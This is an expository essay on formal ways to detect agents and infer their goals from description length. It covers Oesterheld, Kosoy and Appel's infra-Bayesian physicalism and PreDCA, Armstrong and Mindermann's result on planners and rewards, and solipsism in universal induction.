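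Suppose the candidate is a block of 20 cells, each on or off, so it could hold about a million structures. A certain goal takes 15 bits to describe, and four of these structures serve it best. A perfectly rational chooser picks each of the four with probability 1/4, so the goal and the structure together take 15 + 2 = 17 bits. The rival explanation is a constant utility function, which rates all histories equally good. If this function takes one bit to state and an indifferent chooser picks a structure at random, the total is 1 + 20 = 21 bits, and the odds favour the goal by 16 to 1.

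If half of all structures had served the goal equally well, choosing among them would have taken 19 bits, and the odds would have been about 8,000 to 1 against the goal. This matches Oesterheld's example of entropy, which increases almost regardless of which objects are present, so we don't suppose that an object wants to increase it.

Oesterheld needs the constant function to deal with things like stones and empty space. In his scheme the probabilities of all utility functions add up to 1 for every structure, so every structure is assigned some goal, but he expects meaningless structures to get mostly constant functions. The 20-cell example shows how this could fail. If all 20 cells are off, the goal that they should be off might take 10 bits to describe, and a rational chooser with that goal has only one option, so the total is 10 bits. That is 11 fewer than with an indifferent chooser,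 so the scheme would conclude that the blank patch very probably has the goal of being blank. Oesterheld relies on P(u) to penalise goals tailored to a particular structure, but a tailored goal takes many bits to describe only if the structure does too.

The problem is worse because every finite set of cells counts as a structure. In a random grid of 30 by 30 cells, about 450 are off, which gives about 2^450 blank structures, one for each selection of those cells. Oesterheld measures how good a history h is by adding up P(u | str@i) · u(h) over all time steps, structures and utility functions, so the preferences of scattered blank cells could outweigh those of anything we would recognise as an agent. He writes that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories. Whether they do depends on how an agent chooses when it is indifferent between its options,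 which he leaves open.

Defining a thing's goal as the purpose someone would have in choosing it also removes the distinction between agents and tools. Someone who wanted to mark a path might put a stack of stones beside it, so by this formula the stack itself has the goal of marking the path.

Oesterheld calls the formalisation a first step and lists further limits. Nobody can compute the sum, and applying it to our world would require complete information about every particle and a translation into real physics. The sum may diverge or depend on the order of its terms. The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but the second counts for twice as much in the total. P(str@i | u) requires an account of rational choice, which decision theorists disagree about.

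### Programs instead of places

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, treat an agent as a program that the physical world runs, rather than as a set of cells, and nobody has to draw a boundary around it in space. They wanted a reasoner to be able to describe the world from a bird's-eye view, as physicists do, and then find itself in the description. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that the reasoner knows its own source code and searches the universe for a place where that code is running. The same search can find other agents.

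A hypothesis in this framework is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the world is running a program if the world would be different had the program's output been different. Kosoy and Appel formalize this criterion with the bridge transform, an operation that takes such a hypothesis and computes what the physical state reveals about the outputs.

Their simplest case has one program with two possible outputs. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for an unlit one, a total of 0.3, and this part of the lamp's behaviour needn't depend on the program. The probability that the program is not running is therefore at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, the limit would be 1, and the lamp would be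 no evidence that anything was running the program.

The test requires the observer to consider outputs that are mathematically impossible. Someone who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask what the world would look like if the sum came out differently. According to Kosoy, the bridge transform with ordinary probabilities implies that nearly every program is always running. The framework therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory by the same researchers in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions. This lets an observer leave a program's output entirely open instead of assigning it a particular probability.

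The bridge transform sets an upper limit on the probability that a program is not running, but not on the probability that it is running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal small features that depend on additional programs. In the lamp example, the program might be running even if the lamp does not depend on it. The method can therefore establish that an agent is present, but not that a world contains none.

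This one-sidedness also restricts which goals an agent can have. Kosoy and Appel argue that, all else equal, an agent's loss must never increase when the universe runs more programs. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is then the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself can never be bad. People can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing, so the framework can't represent some preferences that people seem to have. Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the formalism. The replies she and Appel consider include that humans aren't perfect physicalists and that we should accept the consequence.

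### Scoring a program

A running program needn't be an agent. The position of a falling stone depends on the output of a program that calculates how stones fall. Kosoy and Appel therefore measure how well a program G pursues a goal by comparing it with policies drawn at random, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history of observations and actions. Their definition uses losses, but in terms of a utility function U it becomes

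g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy achieves at least as much expected U as G does].

If one random policy in a thousand does at least as well as G, g is about 10 bits. The direction of the comparison depends on whether it uses losses or utilities. A reader of *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's later work, noticed that the summary had the direction reversed, which would give a highly competent program a score close to zero.

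The observer doesn't know U, so Kosoy gives each utility function a weight proportional to

2^−K(U) / Pr[a random policy achieves at least as much expected U as G does],

which is 2 to the power of g(G | U) − K(U). A goal is plausible if it is short and G is unusually good at achieving it. The exponent also serves as a score for how much of an agent G is. Suppose that a goal takes 15 bits to describe and that G's policy is among the best 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Then g is 40 and the score is 40 − 15 = 25 bits. If a second goal takes 35 bits and G is among the best 1 in 2^50 at achieving it, the score for that goal is only 15 bits, and the odds favour the simpler goal by about a thousand to one.

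Like Oesterheld's formula, the score gives almost no credit for a goal that nearly every alternative would serve equally well. But any system serves one goal better than every alternative would, namely being exactly as it is.

### The goal of doing exactly what the system does

A commenter on *PreDCA* raised this problem for human beings. Let U be 1 for a policy that does exactly what a certain person's brain would do, and 0 for every other policy. If the random policies are drawn uniformly from all sequences of actions, and the person performs more actions than the number of bits needed to specify her brain, U seems to count as her goal.

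Suppose a machine ignores its surroundings and performs 1,000 actions, each one of four possible moves. There are 2^2,000 possible sequences, and only one satisfies the goal "do exactly what this machine does". If sequences are drawn uniformly, g is therefore 2,000 bits. If the machine follows a 300-bit program, and turning that program into a goal adds 20 bits, the score is 2,000 − 320 = 1,680 bits. The machine might just be repeating a pattern, yet it scores far higher than the competent program, which scored 25 bits.

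If the 1,000 moves are irregular, the shortest way to specify them is to list them. This takes 2,000 bits, so the goal takes 2,020 bits and the score is −20. Another commenter claimed that with N > 2 possible actions the score always grows without limit, because each further action adds only one symbol to the goal but makes a random match N times less likely. However, a symbol that picks out one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, which is exactly the amount added to g. The contrived goal scores highly only if a short program generates the actions, which is also why Oesterheld's blank patch could have a goal.

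Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. A 300-bit program produces the machine's own policy, so that policy is drawn with a probability of at least 2^−300. This means g is at most 300 bits and the score is at most 300 − 320 = −20. The same calculation works for a machine with a program of any length, because whatever makes the contrived goal short also makes the matching policy more likely to be drawn.

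The same reasoning limits the scores of genuine agents. G's policy does at least as well as itself, so g can't exceed the length of the shortest program for that policy, and the agency score can't exceed that length minus K(U). A program gets a high score only if its goal has a much shorter description than its policy. With this choice of prior, Kosoy's measure therefore applies Dennett's test of a briefer description to programs that nobody has labelled as agents.

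The limit becomes stricter if planning is simple, just as a short interpreter for agents limits the odds between agents and devices. Suppose a program of c bits can take any goal and find a policy at least as good as G's, where c includes any information the planner needs about its place in the world. The probability that a random draw produces this planner with the goal U is then at least 2^−(c + K(U)), so the score is at most c, however competent G is.

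A comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research, raises a similar worry about a related measure of agency. Some programs that are clearly agents may get low scores, because explicit methods of optimisation are simple. Penalising slow programs, as the speed prior does, could raise the maximum possible score, but scores would then depend on how heavily the observer penalises computing time.

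### Agents that could have prevented the observer

Kosoy uses these tools in PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal for making an artificial intelligence serve its user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives its later name as Physicalist Superimitation. The AI has to find its user in a model of the whole world, infer what the user wants, and act on it.

The search begins with precursors of the AI. An agent H is a precursor if H could have followed some policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. The person who switched the AI on qualifies. Her cat may also qualify, because it could have chewed through the power cable, and so may distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth.

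Infinitely many programs could have produced a given precursor's behaviour, so the AI models the precursor as the program with the highest agency score. It must then work out which precursor is the user. Kosoy suggests doing this by competence scores, by a rough model of human beings based on neuroscience, and by causal closeness to the AI. To measure closeness, the AI calculates how much information about a hypothetical random action of its own would reach each agent, and how soon. Someone sitting at the screen would learn of it almost at once. Another step discards hypotheses in which a hostile agent is simulating the AI's world.

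Kosoy acknowledges a gap in the definition of a precursor. If H is certain to create the AI under a hypothesis, then supposing that H doesn't create it contradicts the hypothesis, and the framework can't evaluate the supposition. The most obvious creator could therefore go undetected. She suggests that the AI also consider vaguer versions of the hypothesis in which H might not create it, provided that they aren't much more complex to describe.

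The definition is useful because it identifies agents by what depended on them, so the AI can apply it without knowing their boundaries in space. But it finds only agents that had power over the AI's existence. A creature on another continent that couldn't have affected the AI's construction isn't a precursor, even if it has a high agency score. Kosoy's main concerns include possible conceptual holes in the definition and the lack of a concrete plan for building a good enough classifier.

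### Interventions, entropy and blankets

Some methods use a criterion other than the shortest total description. *Discovering Agents*, a paper from DeepMind, proposes roughly that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a house so that the heater cools the rooms. An existing thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the rooms are cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by this test. If its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes.

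The test excludes the machine that repeats a pattern, because the machine would make the same moves whatever they led to. It also distinguishes a path's cause from its appearance, which comparing code lengths on a single record cannot guarantee. However, the observer must be able to change the world or have a model that can predict the results of doing so. The analysis also starts from a given set of variables, so someone has already chosen to consider the heater and the room temperature.

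*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses maximum entropy instead. It takes a utility function and a level of success, and finds the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. The better this policy predicts a system's actions, compared with a uniform guess, the more goal-directed the system is. Suppose there are four possible moves and one is always best. A system that always makes the best move scores 2 bits per decision, and one that makes it 90 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three, scores 1.37 bits.

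These figures are savings in code length, so the measure resembles compression, but it doesn't count the length of the goal's description. If the utility function can be anything, the goal of doing exactly what the system does predicts a deterministic system perfectly and gets the full 2 bits per decision. MacDermott and colleagues define the measure for a known utility function, a class of utility functions or a set of variables, so the observer has to choose these in a way that excludes contrived goals. They tested their algorithms in small experiments with causal models and Markov decision processes, where the decisions are already marked.

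An agent's boundary can be defined as a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once an observer knows their values, the system's internal variables give no further information about anything outside. The blanket consists of sensory variables, through which the world affects the system, and active variables, through which the system affects the world. Some information about the outside remains in the internal variables for every real boundary, so a practical search has to tolerate a small amount of it.

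One implementation of this search takes a record of unlabelled variables and discards those that hardly change. It groups the rest by how much information they share, then checks whether each group has a blanket. If the check fails, it tries again with fewer groups. In tests on simulated agents, which were simple state machines in a shared environment, it quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated separate agents that did the same thing as a single agent, as it would a field of solar panels that all respond identically to the sun. It misclassified variables that seldom changed unless the record was long.

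Merging agents that interact is a serious failure, since an observer usually has to find other agents among creatures that compete, trade or talk. Tolerating more leakage might allow the search to separate them, but it would also admit groups of variables with no real boundary. The blanket condition also involves no goals. A stone's surface separates its interior from its surroundings about as well as an animal's skin does, so telling stones from animals requires another test.

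Description length could help with both problems. Two chess players' moves depend so closely on each other that a search for independent groups may well combine the players. But the hypothesis that one player wants White to win and the other wants Black to win is very short, and it predicts both players' moves better than any equally short rule or goal for the pair. An observer could use shared information to propose candidate groups, then keep the division into agents that gives the shortest total description of the record, including the bits needed to state the division.

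## Why simplicity alone does not reveal what an agent wants

The hypothesis that a chess player wants to win predicts her moves only if she usually finds good ones. Suppose she plays well but has one weakness. Whenever her queen can take a pawn that only a knight guards, she takes it, and the knight takes her queen. An observer assumes that she wants to win and makes a random mistake on one move in ten. If she has 30 legal moves, each of these captures has a probability of 0.1/29 and takes 8.2 bits to encode. A hypothesis that includes the weakness and predicts the capture with 90 per cent reliability needs 0.15 bits. If describing the weakness takes 40 bits, the total encoding under the longer hypothesis is about the same length after five captures and 120 bits shorter after twenty.

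The observer can use those 40 bits to describe either a flaw in how the player chooses moves or a part of her goal. Perhaps she wants to win but overlooks knights, or perhaps she sees the knight and enjoys giving up her queen for a pawn. Both explanations predict the same moves. An observer who allows only for random errors, as in the goal mixtures for telling agents from devices, has to treat the weakness as part of the player's goal and would conclude that she likes losing her queen.

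### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate the two places formally. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what a person wants. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a rule that says what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

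p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Further observation then can't help the observer choose between the pairs of planner and reward function that produce this policy, because every such pair correctly predicts everything the person would do.

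Without further assumptions, an agent's policy π doesn't rule out any reward function. A planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given forms a compatible pair with every reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as an instance of Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

The ambiguity is much milder if the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. It states that, for one standard planner in a known environment, behaviour determines the reward up to a potential that depends only on the state. Roughly, adding a bonus for reaching a state and taking it back when the agent leaves changes none of the agent's choices. If the planner is unknown, behaviour no longer narrows down the reward this far. *Jointly Modeling Preferences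 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from choices in games, notes that the same preferences canassign an action different values, depending on the assumptions about planning or about the other player.

### Five explanations of one chess player

The natural remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Suppose the player always makes the same move in the same position, and the shortest program that produces her moves is 2,000 bits long. The program searches for a win and overlooks knights that guard pawns. The lengths below are invented to illustrate how the pairs compare.

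| Planner | Reward | Bits | What would serve this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the highest reward, overlooking knights | 1 for winning, −1 for losing | 2,000 | Helping her win |
| The same search with every comparison reversed | −1 for winning, 1 for losing | 2,000 | Helping her lose |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move the program picks, 0 for others | 2,040 | Playing as she does, blunders included |
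| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move the program picks, 0 for others | 2,040 | Any move except hers |
| Plays the program's move whatever the reward | Always 0 | 2,015 | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Their proof that such pairs are always nearly as short as the shortest one has three steps:

1. Take the shortest compatible pair and apply its planner to its reward. This produces the policy, and the instruction to do it is short.
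2. Turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the last row, this means writing a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero. For the third row, it means writing a reward of 1 for following the policy and a planner that picks the action with the largest reward, which takes a few lines in most programming languages.
3. Add up the instructions. If they take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The constant c does not depend on how complicated the person is.

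The second row needs only a reversal of signs. If reversing the signs adds bits to one pair, reversing them again removes those bits, so neither version is shorter in general. For example, choosing the lowest number is as easy to program as choosing the highest, and a reward for losing is as easy to state as a reward for winning.

No way of helping the player comes close to the best result under both rewards in the first two rows, R and −R. Its shortfalls from the best result under R and under −R always add up to the whole distance between the best and worst results, so at least one shortfall is half that distance or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more general form of this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

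The argument depends on the reference machine, as the paper acknowledges. The proof requires its instructions to be short, which excludes languages that give the correct pair a one-symbol code. This seems fair, since only someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language around it.

### Is the correct pair longer than the others?

The proof shows only that degenerate pairs are close to the shortest in length. In the table, the third pair is 40 bits longer than the first, so a Bayesian who weights pairs by simplicity would favor the first by about a trillion to one. If the pair that people would call correct is also the shortest, simplicity is enough to reject the last three rows, and only the reversed pair remains a serious rival.

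The same construction works in physics. Any history of the universe can be explained by an empty starting state and a law that specifies the whole history. If the shortest way to state the history is to run the real laws from the real starting state, this contrived law has to contain both and add something, so the explanation is longer. Physicists can also ignore a law with two added minus signs that cancel, because it makes the same predictions. But an observer who wants to know what someone values has to take the values out of the pair and use them alone, where an extra minus sign would reverse them.

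Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to argue that the correct pair is considerably longer than the shortest one. Their support for this conjecture is mostly qualitative, because formally defining the correct pair would probably already solve the problem.

They begin with how detailed human biases are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct pair has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and how far every other decision falls short of the person's own aims. Degenerate pairs contain almost none of this detail; in the third row of the table, for example, the chess player never makes a mistake.

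This shows that the correct pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. The argument therefore depends on the conditional complexity K(biases | policy). If a short program can calculate the biases from the policy, K(biases | policy) is small and the argument fails. It is small in chess because an ordinary chess program, once told that the aim is to win, can find every blunder by comparing the player's moves with its own. Nobody has written down rules that define winning for a whole human life, so K(biases | policy) could be very large for people.

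Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any decomposition of a person's behaviour into what they want and how they choose contains a large amount of information about whoever made it, as well as about the person it describes. They point out that people disagree about which behaviour is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People gave different answers to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles on which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values.

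Disagreement may not amount to many bits, however. If people waver among a thousand decompositions, choosing one takes only ten bits. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Like any failed search for a short program, this is only weak evidence that none exists. People's brains may contain something like a planner and a reward, and the shortest program for their behaviour may run both, but the reversed pair would still be just as short.

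### What the replies assume

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions that don't follow from simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. Each of the main replies to their argument can be read as proposing what to assume.

Changing the measure of simplicity isn't enough. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the last row of the table, where the reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the third and fourth rows. If both must be about equally complex, we can still treat the player as indifferent when she plays White and as greedy when she plays Black.

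Counting computing time doesn't help much either. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner may have to run the 2,000-bit program once for each of 30 legal moves, but if each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the penalty is only log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even this penalty nearly disappears if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then find the program inside and run it once.

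A more substantial reply uses what we know about minds with limited resources. If overlooking a knight saves effort and enjoying the loss of a queen serves no known purpose, the observer has a reason to put the 40 bits in the planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) develops such a model, explaining irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and inferring the hidden details from a person's actions. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and it describes its memory model as probably too simple for sophisticated agents. The assumption that people do well within their limits may well be true, but it comes from psychology and doesn't follow from a preference for short programs.

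Evolution could supply a similar prior if our biases were good shortcuts in our ancestors' environments. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach would be extremely difficult to carry out, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The two can differ, for example when people use contraception.

In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose complete algorithm the observer knows. The agent repeatedly presses the first of two buttons. If someone presses a third button, marked X, the agent switches to the second, and if someone presses X again, it switches back. The agent may value the first button, in which case X overrides its will, as coercive brain surgery would. It may value the second, in which case X frees it from a constraint. Or X may change which button it enjoys. One reader replied that the answer depends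 on biology, since pressing X must have damaged the agent if its evolutionary fitness falls afterwards, but that would settle the question only for someone who already accepted fitness as the standard of damage.

Internal evidence can reveal more about what an agent wants when its algorithm has more parts. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house of three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain the call. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she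 wants the money, but if it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob to win.

The observer must still know that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really is her chance of winning. Brain activity has no labels, so someone has to decide which activity represents a belief and which a desire. Interpreting what people say raises a similar difficulty. If the chess player groans after losing her queen, most of us would conclude that she didn't want to lose it, but this assumes that she knows what she wants and isn't pretending. Groaning is part of her policy too, and in the third row of the table, the explanation is that she is rewarded for groaning.

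Another of Armstrong's readers proposed that the person should be much better than chance at achieving the reward, and that the planner should be quick to compute. Kosoy's agency score, which subtracts the length of a goal from a measure of competence, also uses the first idea. Requiring competence handles the reversed pair well, because the chess player is far worse at losing than someone who moves at random. The assumption is short and plausible, and it removes many bad explanations, but it could be false. Another reader asked what would happen if human actions were, without our knowing it, making the future worse than random actions would. An observer who assumed competence would conclude that we wanted the worse future.

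Measuring competence also doesn't reliably identify mistakes. The player is always at least as good at a goal that includes her blunders as at one that doesn't, so the measure tends to count blunders as things she wanted unless the penalty for length prevents it. The reader who proposed the test noticed that it tends to pick out simple subgoals, and in chess it might pick out capturing pieces instead of winning.

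Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward takes at most one bit, but that a great many rewards simpler than the right one would remain. He thought that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the right answer by hand. His critic thought a few natural constraints might be enough, and compared the theorem to concluding that an equation must be very hard because zero doesn't solve it. The theorem shows that simplicity alone isn't enough to identify the reward, but it doesn't show how much more information is needed.

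### Coarse goals and fine ones

Even an observer who knows the planner has to decide how precisely to state the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or to secure it for later. Adding a condition to the description of a goal always gives a more specific goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that telling the two apart is very difficult without a precise definition of both.

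Experiments can separate some of these goals. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse ignores it, hunger alone does not explain its behaviour. But each experiment tests only the conditions that someone thought to vary. If 20 yes-or-no conditions remain untested, about a million goals fit everything the mouse has done. These goals may lead to different behaviour in a new maze, where the observer most needs a prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent. It presents these bounds as a theoretical limit on what can be predicted from behavioural data alone.

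Description length still favours one goal over another here, because each added condition takes more bits. If "before noon" takes ten bits and the mouse has only ever run in the morning, the goal without that condition is favoured by about a thousand to one. Those odds come entirely from the description language, not from any observation of the mouse. In a language with a short word for yellow things and none for cheese, the simplest goal would be to reach something yellow.

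Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside the system would help. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese but be aware only of looking for something yellow. They also cite experiments in which mouse brains encoded progress through a task without needing to represent the goal explicitly.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable there. But the experiment shows only that these particular classifiers failed on raw weights, and doesn't rule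 out using other internal evidence. The networks also sorted points into classes and had no goals in the sense of planning for an outcome, and neither task was a finer version of the other. Testing each network on points from both tasks would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

They also argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since any measurement reflects the fit between a system and the model used to describe it. That seems too strong if the question is only whether some goal shortens the description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* separates that question from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to identify the goal a system is pursuing. Suppose that eight goals have descriptions of equal length and predict a player's moves equally well. None of them can have a probability above one in eight, but the agent mixture adds their weights, so the tie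 does not weaken the evidence that she has a goal. Every row of the chess table likewise contains the same program, which searches for checkmate. An observer could become confident from her moves alone that they are organised around checkmate, but would still need a further assumption to say that she hopes for it.

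## Whether other minds appear in a universal inductor's account of its observations

A universal inductor predicts how a single stream of data, its own observations, will continue. It can't take for granted that other agents exist, as an observer does when asking whether a chess player hopes for checkmate. A reasoner who predicts only her own next observation may seem to have no reason to reject solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

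### One stream of data

The forum post *Solomonoff's solipsism* claims that Solomonoff induction assigns zero probability to the existence of anyone else. It argues that every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states, each with exactly one successor, so it cannot include a second observer. The author later limited the claim to deterministic computation. A commenter pointed out that this restriction makes no difference, because deterministic and non-deterministic machines can compute the same functions.

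The main reply in the comments is that the post confuses a program with its output. A program can contain the laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of its history and an observer with particular sense organs, even if its only output is a probability of 0.9 that the observer's next bit will be a zero. It can also describe a universe that lasts forever while predicting that the data will soon stop because the camera supplying them is about to break.

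This reply disposes of the zero. But the post's author answered that the larger reality is an extra that appears nowhere in Solomonoff's theory, and it's true that the theory scores only forecasts. To have grounds for believing in other people, an inductor needs most of its weight on programs that contain them, and not just some of it. One commenter suspected that a general model of the universe plus a "you are here" of fixed size would be close to the shortest program for the data. If that is right, there is an argument for other minds from description length:

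1. Simple laws and a pointer to the observer take fewer bits than a program that produces the observer's data without a world.
2. Those laws lead to a world with other people in it, and leaving them out would take extra code.
3. Most of the inductor's weight therefore goes to programs that contain other people.

### A world and a pointer

The pointer is the subject of work by Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He divides a hypothesis into a program q, which generates a whole universe as a string of bits, and a program s, which extracts from that string what one observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce the observer's record exactly, his rule selects the one with the smallest

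Length(q) + Length(s).

Without the second term, the winner would be absurd. A very short program can write the natural numbers in binary one after another, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete description of our universe. That output predicts nothing until we specify where to look in it, which takes as many bits as describing the universe.

Locating an observer takes far fewer bits in a world with simple laws. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Choosing the Earth from eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that.

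The figure of 111 bits leaves out most of what s has to do. A place in a list of stars is useful only if the program can recognise stars and sort them by age. Hutter mentions coordinates in space and time as an alternative, which would take more bits but avoid the lists. Even then, s has to specify how to turn the state of some nerves, or of a camera's sensor, into the observer's data. If all this takes a million bits, s and the physics together come to about 145 kilobytes, the size of a small digital photograph.

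The record of a lifetime is far longer than that, but much of it may be unpredictable on any hypothesis. For probabilistic theories, Hutter adds the log loss on the data to the length of the two programs. A rival theory that doesn't model a world has to encode the same unpredictable bits, so the comparison depends on the regularities. Suppose a camera turns away from a burning candle and turns back a quarter of an hour later. The candle is shorter, and a program that predicts this has to keep track of something the camera wasn't recording. If the program also does this for the tides, the traffic and the contents of every drawer, it contains a model of a world, even if its author didn't intend it to.

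The premise is therefore plausible for long and varied records, although nobody has written either program and compared them. It fails for short ones. For a one-minute record of a blank wall, a program that predicts no change gives a description about a million bits shorter than one based on physics.

### Leaving other people out

Once a program specifies the physical laws and starting conditions, other people add few bits, because they follow from those laws and conditions. A solipsist's program could run the same world and delete everyone except the observer, but it would need a rule for recognising people and a way to replace their effects. For example, if the observer hears a friend speak, the program has to compute what the friend would have said. The shortest way to do that may be to simulate the friend, in which case the program still contains the friend.

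Deleting the friend doesn't always require a new rule. If the laws are probabilistic, a program describes many possible histories, and in a few of them no friend exists and random movements of the air produce the voice. These histories need no extra code, but they are very improbable. If the voice answers 50 yes-or-no questions correctly, getting them all right by chance adds a penalty of 50 bits to the far larger penalty for producing speech at all. Among the histories that fit the record, those with a friend have almost all the probability.

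An inductor that penalises slow programs favours smaller worlds, but only slightly if each doubling of the running time counts as one bit. Simulating one star instead of 3 × 10^22 would then save about 75 bits, and the code that fakes the light of the missing stars would have to be shorter than that. Leaving other people's brains out of a simulation of every atom on Earth would save almost nothing.

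The argument also treats the observer and other people alike. If we change the 33 bits that pick out one person, s extracts somebody else's data from the same world. (That person can't be another universal inductor, because the world is computable and a universal inductor is not.) A solipsist could still claim that only one set of nerves comes with experience. This claim lengthens the description without improving any forecast, which counts against it, but it concerns experience, which neither q nor s describes.

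### Programs that no observation can separate

The case for the friend is strong because the friend's behaviour shows up in the data. Suppose instead that program A simulates the whole Earth, and program B does the same but leaves one remote island empty. If nothing that happens on the island ever affects the observer's data, A and B will always make the same predictions.

If specifying the empty island takes 200 bits, the prior alone gives A 2^200 times the weight of B, or odds of about 10^60 to 1 in favour of the islanders.

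The choice of reference machine therefore matters more than usual, because no evidence will ever distinguish A from B and outweigh that choice. In a language with a built-in instruction that skips whatever the observer can't detect, B could be the shorter program, and an inductor using that language would permanently favor B, which leaves out the islanders. The friend's inclusion depends less on the language, because in any language a program that predicts what she says has to contain something that computes it, though this might be a compact model of her goals and habits instead of a model of her brain.

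The inductor can predict without resolving any of this, because its forecasts would be the same whichever program had all the weight. To find out whether it "believes" in islanders, we would have to inspect the programs, identify the people in each, and add up the weights of those that contain islanders ourselves.

### Naming a single world

A method that selects one model can't avoid the issue this way. Hutter's rule, which has the two-part form of minimum description length, selects one pair, so we can ask who lives in the universe that q generates. He remarks that one might even try to argue that a non-trivial q in the best pair is evidence for an objective reality.

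The suggestion is weaker than it looks, partly because Hutter assumes an objective world that is independent of any particular observer. The division between q and s is also less definite than their total length. Hutter describes a universal theory whose program runs every computable universe and is short because it contains nothing specific to ours. The observer's program must then specify which universe to look at, which it can do by including the original q. Hutter shows that this increases the total length by only a constant.

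One can empty the world in the same way, by letting q generate nothing and having s first run the old q internally, then extract the observer's data from the result. The total again changes only by a constant. "There is one universe", "every computable universe exists" and "nothing exists outside the observer's own program" make very different claims about who exists, yet their description lengths differ only by amounts that depend on the reference machine. The rule will always select one of these hypotheses, but a change of programming language could change which one.

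According to Hutter, predicting from the shortest program alone can also, in theory, lead to errors that the weighted mixture would avoid, though he thinks this seldom matters in practice.

MDL with practical codes can't simulate universes. If some of its candidate models include people as causes of the voices and footprints, and including them shortens the total description, MDL selects a model with people in it. This gives a definite answer where the mixture gives none, but the answer depends on whether someone included people in the candidate models.

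### Starting from one observer's state

A different response is to accept the solipsistic starting point and try to derive everyone else from it. The physicist Markus Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, does this by making universal induction a law of nature. He describes an observer at any moment by a finite string of bits, the observer state, which contains everything the observer currently perceives and remembers, consciously or not. There is no external world in the postulates. If the state is now x, the next state is x with one more bit b, and the chance of each b is

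P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a normalised version of the universal prior.
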